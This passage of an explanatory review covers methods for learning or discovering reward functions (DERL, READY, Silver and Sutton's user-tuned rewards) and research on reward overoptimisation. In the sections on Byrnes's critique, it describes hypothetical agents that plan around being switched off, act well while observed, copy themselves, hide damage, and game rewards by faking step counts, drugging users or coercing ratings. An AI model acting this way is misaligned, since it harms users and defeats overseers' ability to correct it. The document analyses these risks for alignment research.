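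$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, v(\phi)\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi) \,\right].$$

Suppose the proposer has a single weight and can write only two formulas. It picks F with probability $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$ and G otherwise. At $\psi = 0$ each has a probability of 50%, and the slope of the log-probability is 0.5 for F and −0.5 for G. If agents trained on F score 0.9 and those trained on G score 0.1, the gradient is

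$$0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.5) + 0.5 \times (0.1 \times (-0.5)) = 0.2.$$

After a step of size 1, the proposer writes F 55% of the time. The calculation uses the two scores and the proposer's probabilities, but no information about how the agents learned.

LIRPG instead differentiates through the agent's update, so it can calculate the effect of changing any parameter of the reward. To find the effect of changing 0.5 to 0.6 in a formula, DERL has to write both formulas and train an agent on each. The word "differentiable" in DERL's title therefore applies only to the proposer, and a revised version of the paper renames the method Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning.

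Pappalardo and colleagues treated the agent's learning as a black box in the same way. In DERL, every sample requires a full training run, but its score reflects the whole run, not just one update. The approach also suits DERL's formulas, which are text and can't change by infinitesimal amounts.

### How well the formulas work

ALFWorld simulates household tasks and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, both in text. For these, $g_1$ is success at the task, and the other three primitives rate the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of an episode. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four runs:

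| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the primitives | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| DERL | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, changing rewards | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

A plain average of the primitives brings most of the benefit on familiar ALFWorld tasks but hardly helps on new kinds of task, where DERL's formula more than doubles the success rate. In the last row, the agent trains on a series of formulas, each selected for an agent already trained on the earlier ones. This doubles the success rate on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but adds almost nothing on new ones.

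DERL needs many training runs, so its advantage could come simply from trying more rewards. To check this, Cheng and colleagues compared three proposers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, giving each the same primitives and 56 training runs. The first was DERL's trained model. The second was GPT-4o, which saw the previous round's formulas and scores but whose weights were not updated. The third was DERL's small model without any training, which amounts to random search.

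| Proposer | Average accuracy, first round (%) | Average accuracy, last round (%) | Final agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERL | 75.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| Random search | 76.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

An agent trained on correctness alone reached 75.8%. GPT-4o started with better formulas than DERL's proposer, which fits the idea that prior knowledge helps, but only DERL's proposer improved. This is good evidence that training the proposer has a benefit beyond that of the extra runs.

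This result is weaker evidence against prompting in general. GPT-4o received only a score for each formula, without the term-by-term record that had helped so much in Eureka, and with only four primitives it could make little use of its knowledge of programming. The final lead of two points is an average over three runs, with no measure of how much they varied.

The proposer learns, in part, to avoid useless formulas. In one ALFWorld search, the average score of the eight formulas rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth, while the best score hardly changed, from 0.895 to 0.898. Several early formulas had unbalanced parentheses or penalised success, and by the fourth round the proposer had stopped writing such formulas.

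### A reward curve for imitation

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a single curve instead of a whole reward function. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. For every action in every state, the discriminator estimates

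$$x = \log \frac{\text{how often the expert does this}}{\text{how often the agent does this}}.$$

A reward assignment function turns $x$ into the agent's reward. People had derived several from theory. GAIL, a standard method, uses $\log(1+e^x)$. Chirra and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini combine pairs of existing functions into new ones, and scored about 200 candidates by how closely the trained agent's behaviour matched the demonstrations. The winner was

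$$r(x) = 0.5 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x) \cdot [\tanh(x) + 1],$$

where $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The second factor, including the 0.5, equals $\text{sigmoid}(2x)$, so the formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one steeper than the other:

| $x$ | How often the agent does this, compared with the expert | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7.4 times as often | 0.13 | 0.002 |
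| −1 | 2.7 times as often | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0 | Equally often | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.37 times as often | 1.31 | 0.64 |

Values near −2 are typical of an agent that acts almost at random. GAIL still rewards such behaviour, but the discovered function gives it almost no reward. The discovered function also never exceeds 1, which may keep training stable. In a test, the product of the two factors worked better than either factor alone.

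The search took three hours and used only a simplified version of Space Invaders, on which the discovered function brought the agent 20% closer to the demonstrations than GAIL did. It also did clearly better than the human-designed functions on two other simplified Atari games. On simulated walking robots and similar tasks, it had a higher average than the human-designed functions but a slightly lower median than one of them. The result was not due to chance, since a repeated search found curves of nearly the same shape.

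The designer fixes the demonstrations and the measure of similarity. A new agent needs demonstrations of its own task but no extrinsic reward. The discriminator still has to learn what the expert does in each task, so the discovered curve is only a small part of the reward. This probably helps the curve work on new tasks.

### Rewards for training optimisers

*READY* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to optimisers, programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function by trying different inputs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the optimiser while it runs, for example by switching between search strategies. After each adjustment, the policy receives a reward that reflects whether the change helped. People had previously written these rewards by hand.

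READY searches for rewards for three such policies at once. A language model revises each reward using its failures and history, and reuses ideas from the rewards for the other two. The designer fixes the final score, which measures how close the optimiser gets to the lowest point. A new policy then trains on the finished reward program. The search took 7 hours, compared with about 14 for three separate Eureka searches.

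The new rewards beat the handwritten ones in 36 of 48 comparisons, which tested each of the three policies on 16 functions. The gains differed greatly in size. For one policy, the new reward cut the remaining error on one function by 70%. For another, all 12 wins were by less than 9%, although results varied widely from run to run.

According to the published formulas, the search chose its rewards by their scores on the same 16 functions that Huang and colleagues describe as unseen. The policies themselves trained on eight other functions. The final comparison reduced the effect of chance by repeating each test 51 times instead of three, but it used the same 16 functions. When a language model adapted one of the rewards to a fourth optimiser, the reward improved 13 of the 16 results. This is some evidence that the reward is useful with other optimisers, though only on these functions.

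### Training runs, noise and the score

A DERL search takes 40 to 128 training runs. For mathematics, each run can take up to 3.5 hours on its own set of chips. Cheng and colleagues found that four formulas per round worked as well as eight on GSM8K, which halves the number of training runs. Eureka could do 400 runs per task because its simulator trains many copies of a robot at once on graphics chips.

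With so few runs per candidate, chance affects which reward is selected. In the fourth round of the ALFWorld search, DERL's proposer wrote the same formula three times, and the three agents scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. All eight scores in that round lay between 0.824 and 0.898, so the ranking of the better formulas was unreliable. The proposer's training can also amplify such differences, because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. Once all the formulas work, that spread is small, so a lucky run has a large effect on the proposer's training.

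Picking the reward with the highest score also makes that score look too good. If 16 rewards are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points above the true value on average, and a larger search widens this gap.

The remedy is to test again. *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022), which describes a search over learning algorithms, rescores all the surviving candidates with new random seeds before choosing among them, then tests the chosen ones in different environments with a third set of seeds. DERL keeps its test data out of the search. Accuracy on that data rose along with the validation score, so overfitting to the validation data was probably limited.

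If a score measures the wrong thing, new seeds and data won't correct it. Ma and colleagues found this with a simulated humanoid that learned to run. A person watched the agent and described what to improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. The resulting agent ran slightly slower than the one with the best score, but its gait was steadier, and most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

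## A proposed reward guided by users, and the objection to it

A person improved the humanoid's gait by commenting on what the agent had learned. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose using such feedback continually to adjust the rewards of agents that act in the real world for months or years. David Silver helped develop the meta-gradient method for tuning the return, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their proposal is a few paragraphs in a book chapter, with no algorithm or experiments.

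They argue that if an expert rates an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They therefore prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's report of how a cake tasted. No single signal covers everything that users want, so a neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and combine many signals into one reward. Users would report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would tune the network.

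Silver and Sutton describe this as bilevel optimisation, which several gradient methods also use to adjust a reward. The agent learns from the network's reward in an inner loop, while an outer loop uses user feedback to change the network. The designer decides which signals the network receives and how users give feedback, and the outer loop learns how to turn the signals into a reward. Nobody has to write an extrinsic reward for each task, but the outer loop never finishes, so the agent depends on feedback for as long as its reward may need correcting.

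### A fitness assistant

In one of their examples, a user asks a health assistant for help getting fitter, and the network returns some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. Silver and Sutton don't specify the function or the method of tuning it. As an illustration, suppose that the reward is 1 point per thousand steps plus 1 point per hour of sleep, and that heart rate is the same under two daily plans:

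| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward before feedback | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 8 | 8 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Hard | 12 | 6 | 18.0 | 11.7 |

The assistant recommends the hard plan. After trying both, the user reports being exhausted and prefers the moderate one. One Bradley–Terry training update, with a step size of 0.2, changes the weights to about 0.30 per thousand steps and 1.35 per hour of sleep, so the moderate plan now gets a higher reward. The user has answered only one question, while the tracker supplies data all day. This difference is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning.

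Silver and Sutton also present this as a safety benefit, because trial and error can often correct a mistaken reward step by step. In their example, an agent is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and the outer loop changes the reward when people show concern, before paperclip production uses up the Earth's resources. People similarly revise the goals they set for each other after seeing someone exploit them. Silver and Sutton add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

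### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making reinforcement-learning agents safe, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that such agents may become far more powerful than today's systems, but he expects this plan to produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

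He distinguishes two kinds of failure in his argument. Specification gaming, which he treats as another name for reward hacking, happens when the reward function gives high reward for behaviour that the designer didn't want. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course, as the designers wanted.

Goal misgeneralisation happens in the agent's value function. An agent that plans ahead uses its value function to judge plans that it hasn't tried, and those estimates may be wrong even if the reward function is right. In the corridor with a green sign over the right-hand exit, a correct reward for leaving on the right could still produce value estimates that increase as the robot approaches the sign. These would mislead the robot in a corridor where the sign hangs on the left. Byrnes gives the human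 example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains would register a high reward if they took it, but they assign the plan a low value beforehand.

A reward tuned by users could reduce specification gaming, as it did when the exhausted user changed the weights. It doesn't correct the value function directly, since the agent first has to act and receive the new reward. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says that an agent that never stops learning will usually correct its own misgeneralisation in this way, unless it takes an irreversible step, such as editing its reward function, or deliberately avoids the situations that would prove it wrong.

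### When trial and error stops working

Researchers already deal with both failures through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train an agent, and if they don't like what it does, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. With the boat, they could add rewards for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects the loop to work for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable agents.

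Byrnes thinks it will fail once agents can plan well enough to take the programmers' response into account. An agent with an unwanted goal would plan around being switched off, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It could behave well under observation while it gathered resources and copied itself to other computers. The programmers would see nothing to correct until it was too late. Failed attempts at deception might warn them earlier, but Byrnes suspects they would train away the visible behaviour and assume they had solved the problem.

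The outer loop in Silver and Sutton's proposal is much the same procedure, with user feedback replacing the programmers' inspection. The loop can lower the reward only for harm that users notice and can still report. In the paperclip example, it works only if people become distressed before the damage is irreversible and the agent hasn't found a way to hide the damage or influence the reports.

Byrnes argues that an agent that learns mainly from reward could have such goals because it can observe people and find out what they want without acquiring any wish to help them. Most humans have innate social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that does the same. Language models, by contrast, get most of their behaviour from imitating human text and so pick up human tendencies. Byrnes bases his argument on reasoning about the algorithms,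 reports no experiments, and says it does not describe the language models of the time.

### If every available reward is bad

In Byrnes's reading of the bilevel proposal, which he admits may be wrong, the user has a "good" button and a "bad" button. A small learning system uses the presses to set coefficients on perhaps 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of Facebook likes. He objects that if every setting of the coefficients would lead a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, choosing cleverly among them makes no difference. He calls the range of choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The search in the boxes world likewise succeeded only because its candidate set contained good rewards.

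Byrnes suggests, for example, that the fitness assistant could take the step tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the tracker then registered 100,000 steps, the reward with the corrected weights would be about 40, three times that of the moderate plan. If the user complains and the weight on steps falls to zero, the agent can still raise its reward by drugging the user to make them sleep longer, since 14 hours of sleep earn 18.9 points and 8 hours earn 10.8. Further complaints could remove the weight on sleep too, but then the reward would encourage neither exercise nor rest. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can gain by threatening the user into giving good ratings.

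Byrnes's conclusion follows if every candidate is bad, but he supports that premise only with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he can't find a way to game. A neural network could represent much more than 100 coefficients can. It might count steps only when the heart rate also rises, which would rule out the paint shaker, though not forced exercise. The premise also depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that only sends messages can't drug anyone, so the available rewards may well include one that is good enough for it. Byrnes thinks a good reward function for powerful agents probably exists, but he denies that anyone has found one or that tuning a set of bad rewards would produce one.

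A footnote in the proposal describes a different arrangement, in which the agent's one overall goal is good user feedback and it builds a learned reward as a means to that goal. Silver and Sutton cite a 2004 paper by Chentanez, Barto and Singh for the idea of such an intrinsic reward. In the footnote's arrangement the agent itself pursues good ratings, whereas in the version with two loops it pursues measured signals and a separate process pursues good ratings. Byrnes doubts that the two are equivalent, and objects to the footnote's version because the agent could force people to rate it better or alter them so that they do.

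### Whether developers must solve the problem anyway

One commenter on the post argued that agents can't become extremely capable unless developers largely solve specification gaming first. The commenter cited cheating by two models from early 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Suppose a company asks a million AI researchers to automate their own work, and they write papers that look good to people but contain false results. Progress would stall until someone found a lasting remedy, and the same remedy could help give agents the goals people want.

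Byrnes expected the ordinary debugging loop to remove faults of this kind, because people can see them. For longer projects, he proposed a reward button that a person presses only after checking that the result is real. If the task is to earn a billion dollars honestly, the person waits until the money is in the bank, then investigates how it got there before pressing the button. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but he expected future agents to be able to do this.

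The commenter objected that human grading removes most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the agent would do the entire project and the person would judge only the outcome, much as people can tell whether a phone app works without knowing how to write one. He added that the arrangement would last only until the agent could seize the button, and that it wouldn't work for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years and a wrong argument can convince them. The exchange ended with the commenter saying that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

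The exchange gives good reason to expect developers to fix errors that they can detect and that cost them money. Byrnes's argument concerns errors that stay hidden while the product sells, and the exchange gives much less reason to expect developers to fix those.

Another commenter thought timing matters most. If the patches fail before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment. If they fail long afterwards, AI systems may already have helped to solve the problem. The dangerous case is if they fail in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet do alignment research reliably. Someone replied that this assumes companies learn from their failures, and that so far they haven't.

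A third objection was that users would punish coercion early on, while the agent was still too weak to get away with it, so it would learn not to try. Byrnes compared the agent to the chess program AlphaZero. Early games could teach AlphaZero that losing the queen is bad, but it can still discover a winning queen sacrifice later. An agent that explores well drops an early lesson once it finds a different strategy that earns more reward.

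Someone also suggested that Silver might call the proposal incomplete but say that people will have time to improve it before agents can do existential damage. Byrnes replied that this assumes a workable solution exists, and that nobody will know whether one does until someone finds it.

### How far a fixed reward model can be trusted

Nobody in this exchange tested the proposal, but researchers have measured what happens when an agent optimises a learned reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the language model's score from the gold model rose at first and later fell.

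One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the program generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the optimised policy. The gold score, counted from 0 for the original policy, then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the true gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, and at $d = 5$ it is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the term $\beta d$ becomes $\beta \log d$.

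Random error in the learned reward explains part of this. If the error varies as much as the true quality, and both are normally distributed, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. That would make the gains smaller than they look, but quality would still rise with the score. Quality actually declines, so optimisation must also find answers on which the reward model is wrong in a more systematic way.

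More data and larger reward models gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy worked like stopping early. It limited how far the agent moved but didn't raise the gold score for a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that such penalties significantly reduce reward hacking but also restrict what the policy can learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train the language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits those methods too.

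These results show that a learned reward is reliable only near the behaviour it was trained on. They are weaker evidence for Byrnes's darker predictions, because the exploits that researchers find are usually crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, mentions repetitive and overlong answers, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give apologies high scores. Byrnes makes the same distinction in the discussion, between a language model that prints one word over and over and an agent that skilfully pursues an unwanted goal. Gao and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed during optimisation in all their experiments, which Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

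### How much a little feedback can do

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of feedback. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the divergence from the original policy,

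$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.1 and $K$ is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$, and a million allow $4.9\sigma$, so a thousand times as much feedback raises the limit by only about half. The formula also suggests that $K$, which sets how far to optimise, should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ wastes information and a larger one risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

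Aouad and colleagues checked the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. This supports the claim that a small amount of human data can help a lot, since the first comparisons bring most of the gain. But it also implies that later improvements require far more comparisons. Doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

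The theory assumes that someone picks all the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about their rewards, so its limit may not hold for a system that chooses new questions as the agent changes. It also uses a normal distribution, under which disastrous answers are no more common than brilliant ones. Aouad and colleagues mention a related 2026 model by Marklund and others in which optimising over a very large range of outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability.

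### Updating the reward model as choices arrive

When feedback is scarce, it helps to collect it while the agent trains, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest test of this part of the proposal in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters and updated both it and its reward model after every batch of 64 choices. They compared this with an offline method, which first collects all the choices, using answers from the original language model, and then fits one reward model and uses it to train the language model.

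For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers. The program then requests feedback on pairs of answers about which 100 small networks attached to the reward model disagree. Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments also selected pairs by disagreement among several predictors. For a question about tone, comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be more informative than comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", which mean nearly the same thing.

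With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method did as well as the offline one did with 200,000. The comparison didn't penalize the offline method for a late decline, because Asghari and colleagues saved its policy at regular intervals and used the best version. They also predict that their method would do as well with a million choices as the offline one would with a billion, but that extrapolates the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data.

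With continual updating alone, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of beating another, the signals are normally 0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. Adding 0.05 makes them 0.25 and −0.15, so on balance training makes the sampled answers slightly more likely. Their report gives no explanation for the collapse.

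The experiment is good evidence that a reward can change along with the agent and that this greatly reduces the feedback needed, but it provides little evidence about whether users could correct a dangerous reward. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the "human" choices and also scored the results, so the language model's score would have gone up if it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model compared finished answers without any information about what happened when someone acted on them, so the reward was not grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. The language model also could not threaten the reward model or switch it off. Asghari and colleagues leave agents whose actions have delayed consequences to future work, but those are the agents that Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes about.
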